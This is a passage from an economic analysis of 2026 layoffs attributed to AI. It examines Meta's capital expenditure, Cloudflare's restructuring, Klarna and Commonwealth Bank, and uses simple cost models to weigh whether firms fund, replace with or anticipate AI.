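The layoffs saved much less than $4 billion in 2026. Severance cost $1.18 billion, or about $148,000 per person, and most of those laid off were still included in the reported headcount at the end of June. If their pay stopped at the end of July on average, the company saved about $1.7 billion over the remaining five months. Subtracting severance leaves roughly $0.5 billion, a little more than one day of capital expenditure. The April increase raised the forecast's midpoint by $10 billion, and Zuckerberg said that most of this came from higher component prices, especially for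 memory, which means those price increases alone cost more than the layoffs save in a year.

The layoffs matter more for reported profit. A company deducts wages from profit straight away, but it spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use the machine. This yearly charge is called depreciation. A $5 million purchase that lasts five years lowers profit by $1 million a year. Meta's depreciation and amortisation in the second quarter were $2.0 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $8 billion at an annual rate. A saving of $4 billion would offset about half of that increase.

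However, other pay rose by far more than the layoffs saved. Share-based pay in the second quarter was $7.7 billion, up from $4.8 billion a year earlier. At an annual rate, that increase is about $11 billion, nearly three times the saving from the layoffs. On its second-quarter call, Meta (2026) attributed the growth in compensation, excluding severance, to technical hires over the past year, "particularly AI talent". So a good part of the money Meta moved to AI went to other employees.

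### Why would such a profitable company need the money?

Meta kept 41 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the first quarter of 2026. It could afford its staff, but several of its financial measures then worsened quickly. The figures below come from Meta's results and, for the third quarter, from Gerut and from AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026).

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
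|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Cash and marketable securities | 81.2 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| Debt | 58.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Operating margin | 41% | 31% | 20% |

(A legal charge of $9.9 billion, mostly unrelated to staff or AI, explains much of the drop in the third-quarter margin.)

For comparison, Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $43.59 billion for all of 2025. If a company's capital expenditure uses up all the cash from its business, it has to cut costs, sell assets or raise money from outside.

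Meta also told investors throughout 2026 that its operating income would exceed that of 2025, and in October it kept this target only by excluding the legal charge. Depreciation will keep rising as new data centres open, and Meta can't reverse purchases it has already made. Staff costs are among the few large expenses that managers can change within a year.

Investors added to the pressure. Meta's shares fell 9 percent in after-hours trading when it raised its spending forecast in April, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026). Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global quoted by Gerut, said investors still wanted to know how the spending would lead to returns. Layoffs show investors restraint in one part of the budget while another part doubles, but they don't explain how the spending will produce returns.

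Borrowing limits do not explain the layoffs. Meta raised $24.9 billion in long-term debt in the second quarter, equal to six years of savings from the layoffs. It also bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. In October it announced a new class of non-voting shares that it could use to raise capital. It also said it would move money to AI from Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division. AlphaSense reports that Meta expects the division's loss to shrink from $18–19 billion in 2026 to around $15 billion in 2027, which would save about as much as the layoffs.

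Meta had more than two places to find money, so the trade-off Zuckerberg described was a choice about how much profit to show and whose costs to cut. In his defence, loans have to be repaid, a company can stop buying back shares only once, and layoffs save money every year.

### Funding AI as a convenient reason

A claim that layoffs pay for AI is hard to disprove, because any company that saves on staff and spends on AI can say that one funds the other. Meta could just as truthfully have named other uses for the $4 billion a year that its layoffs save. Reality Labs lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter alone, and the third-quarter legal charge equals about two and a half years of those savings. But chief executives are likely to prefer telling staff that the cuts fund AI over blaming a failed investment in virtual reality or a settlement over harm to teenagers.

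AI spending is a more attractive explanation than these because it lets a company present layoffs as an investment in growth. It is also easier to support than a claim of substitution. The company only has to show that it is spending the money, whereas if it said AI had replaced its support staff, it might have to show that the software can do the job.

Meta's stated reason could still be true. Its capital expenditure almost doubled, and telling employees that they compete with computers for money doesn't make the company look good. But Meta has also made large cuts for other reasons. Three years earlier, when it spent far less on data centres, it cut around a quarter of its staff. The AI spending probably made the May layoffs larger or earlier than they would otherwise have been, but no published figure shows by how much.

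### Oracle and Atlassian

The Next Web describes the same trade-off across the technology industry and writes that companies' explanations "have converged", but its examples are less uniform. Block's co-founder, for example, said that a smaller team could do more with AI, which is a claim of substitution. The article also counts 23,000 job reductions at Meta and Microsoft in one week. That figure apparently includes Meta's unfilled roles and Microsoft's buyout offers, so only about 8,000 were layoffs.

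Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, resembles Meta most. The Next Web reports that it cut up to 30,000 jobs in March 2026 to fund a $156 billion commitment to AI infrastructure, though that motive is the article's description, not a quotation from the company. At an assumed $200,000 a year per job, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $6 billion a year, or about a fifth of the commitment over five years. Payroll savings could therefore fund a meaningful share of Oracle's spending, while at Meta they cover about 3 percent of the spending each year.

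Atlassian's case is different because its main business is software, not data centres. It planned to "self-fund further investment in AI" by cutting 1,600 roles, which suggests that it wanted to pay for new work from its existing budget rather than ask investors for more money. At a software company, though, investment in AI can mean hiring engineers and developing products as well as paying for computing. The Next Web reports that Atlassian also replaced its chief technology officer with two executives focused on AI. If most of the savings went to people with different skills, the cuts fit the reorganisation explanation as much as the spending one.

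All three companies sell AI products or services, so they can hope to recover their spending from customers. Gerut cites Otto's forecast that capital expenditure on technology infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Most firms will never build a data centre, so if the spending explanation applies to them, the money must be going to subscriptions, usage fees and the cost of putting AI into use.

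### What firms that only buy AI spend on it

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed US executives about how much their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026. The question covered software, subscriptions, hardware, training and support from IT staff, so some of the answers include payroll. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and $2,068 in 2026, weighted by firms' employment. Without a cap on the most extreme answers, the 2026 average would be $3,108.

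The typical firm spends far less than the average. More than half of the respondents planned to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, while firms in the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Among the industries that Barrero and colleagues name, professional and business services had the highest figure, at $3,470, while manufacturing firms expected to spend nearly $900.

The table compares these amounts with the average salary of $125,683 at the firms with high AI spending in Ramp's payment data. The last two rows convert Ramp's monthly figures for October 2026 into yearly ones.

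| Firm of 1,000 employees | AI spending per employee per year | Total bill | Equivalent number of salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Fed, typical firm | $200 or less | $0.2 million or less | fewer than 2 |
| Atlanta Fed, average | $2,068 | $2.1 million | 16 |
| Atlanta Fed, top 10% | $2,800 or more | $2.8 million or more | 22 or more |
| Atlanta Fed, professional and business services | $3,470 | $3.5 million | 28 |
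| Ramp, top 10% | $9,612 | $9.6 million | 76 |
| Ramp, top 1% | $122,400 | $122 million | 974 |

Many firms pay lower salaries than this. At half the salary, the numbers in the last column double, and the average AI bill in the Atlanta Fed survey equals the salaries of 33 employees, or about 3 percent of staff. That amount deserves a finance director's attention, but a firm can easily cover it without layoffs, for example by buying less of some other software.

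The expected effect on jobs is also small. Over the following year, executives expected AI to lower their need for college graduates by 0.8 percent and for other workers by 1.1 percent. If firms were cutting jobs mainly to free up money, one would expect larger cuts among graduates, who usually earn more. The figures therefore don't particularly support the spending explanation, although the difference between the two groups is too small to be strong evidence.

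### When usage bills rival payroll

Usage fees could change this, because a firm pays them for every task its agents run and they have no natural limit per employee. On its second-quarter call, Meta listed "third-party AI token costs", the fees it pays to use other companies' models, as one of four main reasons its expenses had grown by 55 percent, along with employee compensation, infrastructure and legal costs. Meta did not give the amount or separate tokens used by employees from those used in its products. For a company with about 75,000 employees, each $1 billion of such fees a year comes to about $13,000 per employee.

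In Ramp's data, AI bills are comparable to payroll at the top 1 percent of firms, but spending data can't show whether these firms laid anyone off to pay for AI. Some may be young companies that planned from the start to have few employees and many agents, and so spent money on AI instead of hiring.

The previous section's condition for layoffs gives a rough threshold for other firms. In its example, 15 percent of staff left each year without any layoffs. A firm with that turnover and an average salary of $125,683 could free about $18,900 per employee by not replacing the people who leave. If it funded AI entirely from payroll, it would need to dismiss people only if its yearly AI bill per employee rose by more than that in a single year. The average increase in the Atlanta Fed survey between 2025 and 2026 was $710. The figure for firms in Ramp's top 10 percent was $9,612, which is well below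 the threshold even if they had spent nothing the year before.

A firm may still choose layoffs if it needs the money within a few months, if hardly anyone is leaving, or if it must replace those who do. But for most buyers of AI, the bill is too small to explain a large layoff, so a company that cuts 10 percent of its staff "to invest in AI" should be able to say what it is buying.

Meta's planned capital expenditure comes to about $1.8 million per employee, several times what an employee costs. Layoffs therefore can't finance its AI data centres, though they can help it meet a profit target or reassure investors. Layoffs could make a real difference to the AI budget at firms between these two extremes, if they spend tens of thousands of dollars per employee on AI, have little spare cash and can't borrow cheaply. One example would be a loss-making software company whose engineers run agents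 all day.

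## When firms reorganise and replace staff instead of retraining them

Some firms say they lay people off because they need different employees rather than fewer. Cloudflare is the clearest example. On May 7, 2026, it dismissed more than 1,100 people, a fifth of its staff, and reported the same afternoon that revenue had grown 34 percent in a year.

Explaining the timing to investors in Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Prince said the company had used AI cautiously in its own work until November 2025, when some employees became "2, 10, even 100 times more productive". Its AI use then rose by more than 600 percent in three months, to more than seven times its earlier level. Prince gave no starting figure, but after years of caution it was probably low. In their email to staff, Prince and Zatlyn wrote that employees from engineering to finance ran "thousands" of AI agent sessions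 a day, which may be only one or two for each of the company's 5,500 people.

Prince later divided every company's staff into three groups. Builders make the product, sellers bring in revenue, and "measurers" track, report on and coordinate the work of the other two. Most of the people he laid off were measurers. Angelo reports that Prince counted middle managers, finance staff, auditors and legal staff in this group. The chief financial officer, Thomas Seifert, said that the cuts reached every function and region but affected few salespeople with quotas.

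Cloudflare's founders chose one large cut because they thought repeated small ones would leave staff uncertain for longer. They promised dismissed staff severance equal to their full base pay through the end of 2026. The email describes the severance in detail and does not mention retraining, although Prince said the company had a record number of job openings.

### Is this substitution under another name?

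Substitution is part of the explanation, since Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, argued that AI now does the measuring. But his most specific figures on AI use concern builders. In research and development, 97 percent of staff used AI coding tools, and AI agents reviewed every change to the code that runs Cloudflare's products. For finance and legal staff, he made only general statements about efficiency. Cloudflare's best published evidence of AI doing people's work is therefore about builders, most of whom it kept.

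Demand can explain this, as it can for Salesforce's support and sales staff. Prince said he would hire more engineers if AI made them more productive, but a finance department that closes the accounts in half the time has no more accounts to close. Angelo cites an Anthropic study that found AI could theoretically do most tasks in finance, law and management, and also in engineering and sales. The people Cloudflare kept therefore differ from those it dismissed in how much extra work the company wanted from them, not in how much of their work AI could do.

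Paying for AI seems to have mattered less. Adam Borg, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, asked how much of the layoffs was meant to offset the cost of AI. Prince didn't give an amount, but said these costs had risen less than at other companies because Cloudflare ran many models on its own chips and could handle simple tasks at "essentially no marginal cost".

### Did Cloudflare have too many people?

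A rival explanation is that Cloudflare had hired too many people and used AI as an excuse. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Angelo quotes, believes that every large company is overstaffed and now has a "silver bullet excuse". Cloudflare was still growing shortly before the cut, from more than 5,000 employees in 2025 to about 5,500 in March 2026, and most of its first-quarter hires were in sales. This makes a delayed correction of pandemic hiring less likely, but it does not rule out that the company had let its support functions grow too large and would have trimmed them anyway.

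Later headcount fits Prince's account, but less closely than some reports suggest. The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026) cites an analysis of LinkedIn profiles by the bank BNP Paribas, in which the number of engineers rose from 1,308 to 1,894 within weeks of the layoffs. Prince confirmed the trend. However, research and development spending was $104.1 million in the second quarter, up only 2.6 percent from the first, according to a transcript of the August earnings call (Statementdog, *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). A 45 percent increase in engineers should have raised spending by more than that, even if many joined late in the quarter.

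Interns may account for some of the difference. Cloudflare had aimed to hire 1,111 of them in 2026, and engineering students who start a summer placement in May or June may well list it on LinkedIn. Some existing employees may also have changed their job titles.

Cloudflare had 4,700 employees at the end of June. Cutting 1,100 of its 5,500 staff would have left 4,400, so it either hired about 300 more people than it lost in other ways or still counted some of those it had dismissed. Prince's guess about 2027 will come true only if the company grows by more than 800 people, or 17 percent, from its June level. Until it does, nobody can tell whether the layoffs changed the mix of staff or only made the company smaller.

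### Did it want higher margins?

The founders wrote that the layoffs were not meant to cut costs. Seifert came close to contradicting them when he said on the earnings call that as revenue grew, "our efficiency and productivity will scale even faster". If revenue grows faster than costs, the profit margin rises.

The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out severance and some other expenses, rose from 11.4 percent in the first quarter to 13.8 percent in the second. It had also risen by 2.4 points between the same quarters of 2025, when there was no such layoff. General and administrative expenses, which normally include finance and legal staff, rose 20 percent, from $63.6 million to $76.3 million. Seifert did not explain the increase on the call, and a one-off cost such as a legal bill could have caused it.

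Cloudflare's third-quarter revenue grew by 39 percent to $782.5 million, according to MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026). The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported an adjusted operating profit of $137.1 million, a margin of 17.5 percent, in *Cloudflare第三季度总营收同比增长39%* (2026).

Cloudflare's restructuring charges allow a rough estimate of how much the layoffs could have raised its margin. In May the company expected charges of $140 million to $150 million, including about $40 million in non-cash charges. That leaves around $95,000 in cash for each of the 1,100 dismissed employees. Since this mostly covered just under eight months of base pay, the average salary was probably about $145,000 a year. Their salaries would total $160 million a year, or $40 million a quarter, which is 5 percent of third-quarter revenue. Without the layoffs, the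 margin might have been 12 or 13 percent instead of 17.5, assuming Cloudflare did not spend the savings on new staff.

However, Cloudflare saved little cash in 2026, because the severance was worth about as much as the salaries it would otherwise have paid through December. It paid $99 million of its restructuring charges in the second quarter, according to Statementdog's transcript. Its adjusted figures improved immediately only because they exclude severance. Under standard accounting rules, it made an operating loss of $67.9 million in the third quarter.

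The layoffs therefore probably raised the margin that investors watch, whatever the founders intended. Financial trouble is not a plausible motive, since Cloudflare had $4.2 billion in cash and securities and was generating more cash than it spent. Shares fell by more than 16 percent on the evening of the announcement, though SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare beats on earnings* (2026) also points to a disappointing revenue forecast.

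### How AI can remove a layer of management

A reorganisation starts with the tasks that make up a job. Suppose four analysts each collect figures, check them, write a monthly summary and discuss it with a department head. AI takes over the first three tasks, which fill three-quarters of their time. Each analyst still has a quarter of a job, and the firm can now combine the remaining work into one post. The person in that post spends the whole week talking to department heads, which may not be what any of the four analysts did best.

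Managers also spend some of their time finding out what other people are doing. Suppose a manager has 30 hours a week for supervision and each employee takes 5. The manager can then supervise six people, a number known as the span of control. If AI prepares the status reports and each employee takes only 3 hours, the span rises to ten.

This has a large effect on the number of managers, because managers need managers too. If N employees do the basic work and every manager supervises s people, the firm needs roughly

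managers = N/s + N/s² + N/s³ + … = N/(s − 1)

A firm with 1,000 front-line employees needs about 200 managers in four layers if each manager supervises six people, but only 111 in three layers if each supervises ten. The firm can therefore remove a layer and almost half its managers even though AI has not taken over any one manager's job and the amount of basic work is unchanged.

The calculation assumes that AI cuts the time needed for every supervisory task by the same proportion. AI can summarise what a team did last week, but settling a dispute between two of its members takes as long as before. A manager with ten people may neglect this part of the job, which would later lead to resignations or mistakes.

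The reorganisation also creates jobs. Someone has to connect the AI system to the company's records, decide what it may access and notice when its reports are wrong. Many of the displaced managers and analysts lack the technical skills for this work, so the firm may dismiss some staff while hiring others.

GitLab, which sells software for developers, followed this pattern in May 2026. It cut 7 percent of its staff, removed up to three layers of management and divided its engineers into 60 autonomous teams, The Next Web reports. Across the technology industry, the hiring tracker TrueUp counted 14 percent more open jobs than a year earlier, but fewer in operations, human resources and general management. Firms can flatten their structure without dismissals, though. Meta moved about 7,000 people to AI projects, although it also laid off 8,000.

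Firms also became flatter as they invested in an earlier generation of AI. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, used CVs and job adverts to measure US firms' investment in AI before generative AI arrived. Firms that invested more ended up with a larger share of junior staff and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. Their workforces also became more educated and more specialised in technical fields.

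These are shares, so they don't show that anybody lost a job. A firm with 100 managers among 1,000 employees that hires 250 junior engineers reduces its share of managers from 10 to 8 percent without dismissing any. Firms that invested in AI also had more highly educated staff to begin with, so some of the change may have been under way before they invested. The finding may not apply to generative AI, which seems to favour experienced programmers over junior ones.

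### Hiring for other jobs or rewriting the same job

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* examines whether US employers are changing which jobs they advertise or what those jobs involve. It uses a sample of 9.4 million adverts from the more than 188 million that appeared between January 2021 and June 2025. One language model extracted the tasks from each advert, and another classified each task by whether AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Tasks that an ordinary chatbot could speed up this much count fully towards an advert's AI exposure score, and tasks that would need extra software count half. For example, an advert for a technical consultant scored 0.87 out of 1, and one for a shop assistant scored 0.07.

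The study then sorts the adverts into groups with the same occupation, industry and seniority, and splits the change in average exposure since 2021 into three parts:

change in average exposure = Σ (change in share × old exposure) + Σ (old share × change in exposure) + Σ (change in share × change in exposure)

"Share" is the fraction of all adverts that belong to a group, and Σ is the sum over all groups. The first part measures the shift in hiring between jobs, the second measures redesign within jobs, and the third measures the interaction between the two.

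Suppose half of all adverts are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for technicians, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.40. Later, analysts make up only 40 percent of adverts, and their exposure has dropped to 0.5 because employers no longer ask them to draft reports. The average is now 0.32. The shift in hiring alone would have lowered the average by 0.04, and the redesign alone by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.08 rather than 0.09 because the redesign applies to a smaller share of adverts.

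In the actual data, the shift in hiring accounted for 52 percent of the movement in exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onward, redesign for 39.5 percent, and the interaction between the two for 8.5 percent. These percentages are based on the size of each part's effect, regardless of whether it raised or lowered exposure. Redesign's share was largest for mid-level jobs, at 45 percent, compared with 24 percent for senior jobs and 18 percent for junior ones.

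Employers advertised fewer jobs that AI could help with, and they also rewrote adverts for the same kind of job to include fewer such tasks. This matters for the choice between retraining and replacing staff, because an analyst can learn a revised version of the same job more easily than a different occupation.

However, the total fall in average exposure was small, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards, or less than 4 percent. Some of the decline also started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, and hiring for senior posts began to move away from exposed jobs in the second quarter of that year, two quarters before ChatGPT came out. At about the same time, higher interest rates hit finance, technology and professional services, the industries with the most exposed jobs. In comparisons of adverts within the same industry, the shift in hiring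 was smaller but did not disappear, and the redesign effect hardly changed.

The study is not presented as evidence that AI caused either change, and job adverts show only what employers want from new recruits. The data would leave out a company that retrained all its analysts and never advertised. For a company that dismissed its analysts and hired others, the data would cover the hiring but not the dismissals.

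### Retrain or replace?

Once a firm has designed the new jobs, it can train existing staff for them or hire people who already have the skills. Retraining costs the firm course fees and the employee's pay during training, and it may fail. Replacing someone involves severance, recruitment and a slow start while the newcomer learns how the firm works. Newcomers with scarce skills may also cost more each year than a retrained employee.

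Let R be the cost of retraining one person, X the cost of replacing that person and p the chance that retraining succeeds. If it fails, the firm has to pay for the replacement as well. Retraining is then cheaper on average if

R + (1 − p)X < X, which simplifies to p > R/X

Suppose a financial analyst earns $120,000 a year, and the firm creates a new post maintaining the AI agents that now prepare the accounts. The figures below are assumptions, except the severance, which is close to the average at Cloudflare.

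| Cost | Retrain | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' pay during training | $60,000 | – |
| Course fees | $10,000 | – |
| Severance | – | $95,000 |
| Recruitment | – | $20,000 |
| Lost output while the newcomer learns the firm | – | $20,000 |
| Higher salary, $15,000 a year for three years | – | $45,000 |
| Total | $70,000 | $180,000 |

When retraining costs $70,000 and replacement costs $180,000 including severance, retraining is cheaper if its chance of success is above 39 percent (70/180). Without severance, replacement costs $85,000 and the threshold rises to 82 percent. Generous severance therefore makes retraining more attractive, because the firm avoids paying it if it keeps the employee.

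Including the cost of delay can reverse the result. Suppose the firm loses $20,000 in output for every month the new post lacks a qualified person, and that hiring takes three months while training takes six. If the training fails, the firm has lost six months and still needs another three to hire. With severance of $95,000, retraining now has to succeed at least 79 percent of the time to be worth choosing over replacement. Without severance, replacement is cheaper even if the training is certain to work. A firm that believes its competitors are reorganising faster will put a high value on each month, which may be why companies in a hurry hire from outside.

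The example also assumes one new post for every old one. If four analysts' jobs turn into one, the firm has no reason to retrain the other three unless it has vacancies elsewhere. Cloudflare had many vacancies, but they were in what Prince called "areas that drive growth", and retraining an auditor as a software engineer takes much longer than six months. Retraining one as a salesperson may be quicker, and Salesforce says it moved some support staff into sales.

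Firms can easily undervalue an employee's knowledge of the business in such a calculation. A finance manager may know which customers always pay late and why one subsidiary is treated differently in the accounts. If nobody has written this down, neither the new hire nor the AI system can use it. The $20,000 in the table could be far too low for someone with 15 years of experience, and the firm may find this out only after that person has left.

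Employment law also affects whether firms replace or retrain staff. US federal law generally requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it does not require severance pay. German law treats a dismissal as unjustified if the employer could have kept the person after reasonable retraining, though workplaces with ten or fewer employees are exempt. These legal differences affected Cloudflare's costs. In August it raised its estimate of restructuring charges to as much as $165 million, including up to $130 million in cash, or about $118,000 per person. In Statementdog's transcript, Seifert explains that the company had put speed first, "particularly internationally".

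### Accenture's judgement about who can learn

In September 2025, Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, told investors that retraining was the firm's main strategy. But she added that it was dismissing people on a "compressed timeline" where, in its experience, reskilling was "not a viable path" to the skills it needed.

Accenture said at the time that it had trained more than 550,000 employees, about 70 percent of its staff, in the basics of generative AI. It had also increased its number of AI and data specialists from 40,000 to 77,000 in two years. Its headcount fell from about 791,000 to 779,000 in the three months to the end of August 2025, but the company expected headcount to grow again over the following year. The fall of 12,000 is all departures minus new hires, so it doesn't show how many people Accenture considered impossible to retrain.

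The training figure is little evidence that Accenture tried hard to keep its staff, because a basic course teaches people to use AI in their present job, and the dismissed employees needed skills for a different one. Accenture did not publish how many people had attempted retraining for a different job or how many had succeeded. In terms of the example, it said that p was too low for some of its staff but did not give its value. Consultancies have an unusually strong reason to hurry, because clients pay them for skills they have now.

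### What German tax advisers planned to do

An experiment in Germany suggests that employers don't necessarily plan dismissals when they learn how much of their staff's work a computer could do. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, using more than 80,000 email addresses from the official register. They asked what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could perform. They then showed randomly chosen respondents a government research institute's estimates: 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors.

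Most employers had underestimated the official figures, and those who saw them raised their estimates, especially for clerks and assistants. They also became more likely to plan further training, and they expected new tasks in legal technology, compliance monitoring and working with AI. Their hiring and dismissal plans did not change on average, and neither did the number of vacancies they advertised. The employers who saw the figures were chosen at random, so earlier differences between the firms can't explain these results.

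German tax firms had good reasons to keep their clerks. Their fees are largely fixed, so a firm whose clerks work faster earns more by serving additional clients, and respondents who saw the figures expected higher revenue and profit. Clerks had also been hard to find for years, which makes replacing them expensive. These employers expected growth in some work, such as compliance monitoring, that Prince would probably assign to measurers.

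The experiment changed employers' beliefs rather than their use of AI, and the official figures covered automation by any kind of computer. Brüll and colleagues found that firms in the industry that already used AI regularly responded by planning fewer dismissals, but also fewer hires. Firms can also report a plan to train staff in a survey without committing to it. Whether these firms will pay for the training, and keep the clerks who fail to learn the new tasks, depends on costs that most of them had not yet faced.

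## When firms cut staff before AI has delivered savings

Unlike the German tax firms, some employers cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later. These layoffs fit the substitution explanation, except that AI is not yet doing the work. Meta nearly did this on a large scale before it called off its second wave of layoffs.

### Why cut before the software works?

Suppose a company expects AI to take over a customer support job in a year's time. If it dismisses the employee now, it saves a year's wages, w, and loses work worth v. It also pays severance, S, which it would owe next year anyway if the AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the company has paid the severance for nothing and must spend H on recruiting and training somebody new. With p as the probability that the AI works, cutting now is cheaper if

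w − v > (1 − p)(S + H)

An employee's work is normally worth at least the wage, so the left side is zero or negative and the company should wait, however confident it is. This can change if colleagues temporarily cover part of the missing work. Suppose the wage is $60,000, the colleagues limit the loss to $45,000, severance is $15,000 and a replacement costs $25,000. Cutting early then pays if p is above 62.5 percent. The colleagues can't keep this up indefinitely, so the company is relying on the software to arrive before they are worn out.

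Managers may also cut staff early to avoid a second round of layoffs, the reason Cloudflare's founders gave for making a single large cut. A manager who can do without 100 people this year, and expects to need 100 fewer again next year, may dismiss all 200 at once.

Another reason to cut staff early is to force the remaining employees to use AI. A team that could ignore a new tool when it had ten people probably can't once it has seven and the same workload. Here the layoff comes first and is supposed to cause the AI use.

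Managers also watch their rivals. *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer of nearly 12,000 executives, personnel managers, investors and employees. In it, 99 percent of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. When nearly everyone expects cuts, a chief executive has to justify making none and will not be alone in making them too early.

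Early cuts can also make the AI less likely to work. People who leave take knowledge that the software needs, and those who stay may resent the AI. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of job reviews by employees alongside hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. They conclude that layoffs made in the name of AI worsen employees' attitudes to it, and that these attitudes are among the best predictors of a firm's productivity when it uses AI. Badly run firms may have both unhappy staff and poor results, so the link between attitudes and productivity need not be causal. But p in the formula may be lower after a layoff than before it.

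### How many executives say they cut early?

In December 2025 Tom Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide for a Harvard Business Review article. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39 percent had made low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, 21 percent had made large cuts, and another 29 percent were hiring fewer people for the same reason. Harvard Business Review's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* reports that only about 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were actually using.

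The 2 percent covers only large reductions, so it should be compared with the 21 percent who had made large anticipatory cuts, not with the 60 percent who had made any. That is roughly 20 executives against 210, or about one to ten.

Staff cuts based on AI already in use are hard to separate from cuts made in anticipation of what AI will do. A bank whose chatbot answers a fifth of its customers' questions might dismiss a third of its agents because it expects the chatbot to improve. Its executives could reasonably describe the cut either way.

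The survey also can't show how many people lost their jobs, because a headcount reduction may come from attrition and executives may differ on what counts as "large" or "moderate". It was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the expectations were right.

Executives may not be candid about their motives either. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, reported by People Matters, 59 percent said they frame cuts around AI because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to budget constraints. Citing future AI is an especially safe excuse because nobody can yet check whether it works.

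McKinsey found far fewer cuts in its survey of May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*). Fourteen percent of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to an overall decline in their workforce over the past year. Eight percent reported an increase, and two-thirds saw little or no change.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. McKinsey asked about total headcount, and the smallest decline on its list of answers was 3 percent. A company that dismissed 200 support agents and hired 200 engineers would have reported no change to McKinsey, but its chief executive could have reported a reduction to Davenport and Srinivasan.

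A year earlier, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents had predicted an AI-related decline in staff, more than twice the share that later reported one. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so the difference does not come from a change in who took part. In 2026, 39 percent predicted a decline over the following year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as the previous group, about 17 percent will see one.

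### What would show that a cut came too early?

When a firm announces layoffs, it is hard to tell whether AI is already doing the dismissed employees' work or the firm only expects it to. In both cases, the firm has bought AI, the employees did work that AI seems suited to, and the firm praises the software in its announcement. Even the firm may not know whether AI has replaced them, because the remaining staff can hide a shortfall for some months by working longer hours.

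The year after the cuts is better evidence of whether AI is doing the work. If it is, the firm handles as many cases as before without extra overtime, longer queues or worse service, and it doesn't bring in contractors or advertise the old jobs again.

Each of these signs can mislead. A firm whose sales double may need more support agents even if its AI works as promised. Another may keep its headcount low by outsourcing the work, or accept worse service to reduce its wage bill. The best single measure would be hours of human work per case, including contractors' hours, at a constant level of quality, but companies seldom publish anything like it.

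### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is the clearest example of a firm reversing such cuts. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of which it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, as People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports. But the union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising, managers were offering overtime and even team leaders were answering phones.

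The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. By August 21 the bank had conceded that workloads had increased and that the roles were not redundant, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or take a payout.

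The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. A fall of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 roles cut, and each call would have to take more than 50 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. Even if calls had fallen by that much, the plan made sense only if the bank expected the bot to take many more, or if the 45 employees did a lot of other work.

The reversal also depended on a union and a tribunal that could make the bank defend its numbers within weeks. At a firm without either, the only visible sign of the same mistake might have been longer waiting times.

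### Klarna and IBM

The Swedish payments company Klarna is probably the most cited case of a firm reversing its staff cuts, though the reversal was fairly small. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that Klarna had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 people in a year through attrition, and that he wanted to cut that to 2,000. In May 2025 he conceded to Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and Klarna began testing a group of remote customer service staff.

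heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that even then he expected the company to shrink from 3,000 employees to 2,500 by the end of the year, with a fifth of the staff leaving. A fifth of 3,000 is 600, so the company could reach 2,500 without layoffs and still hire about 100 people.

Siemiatkowski also denied that the project had failed. According to OODA Loop, he said the assistant was handling 1.3 million queries a month and doing the work of about 800 people. By November 2025 Klarna had raised that estimate to 853, according to Resultsense (2025), a site that summarises business news.

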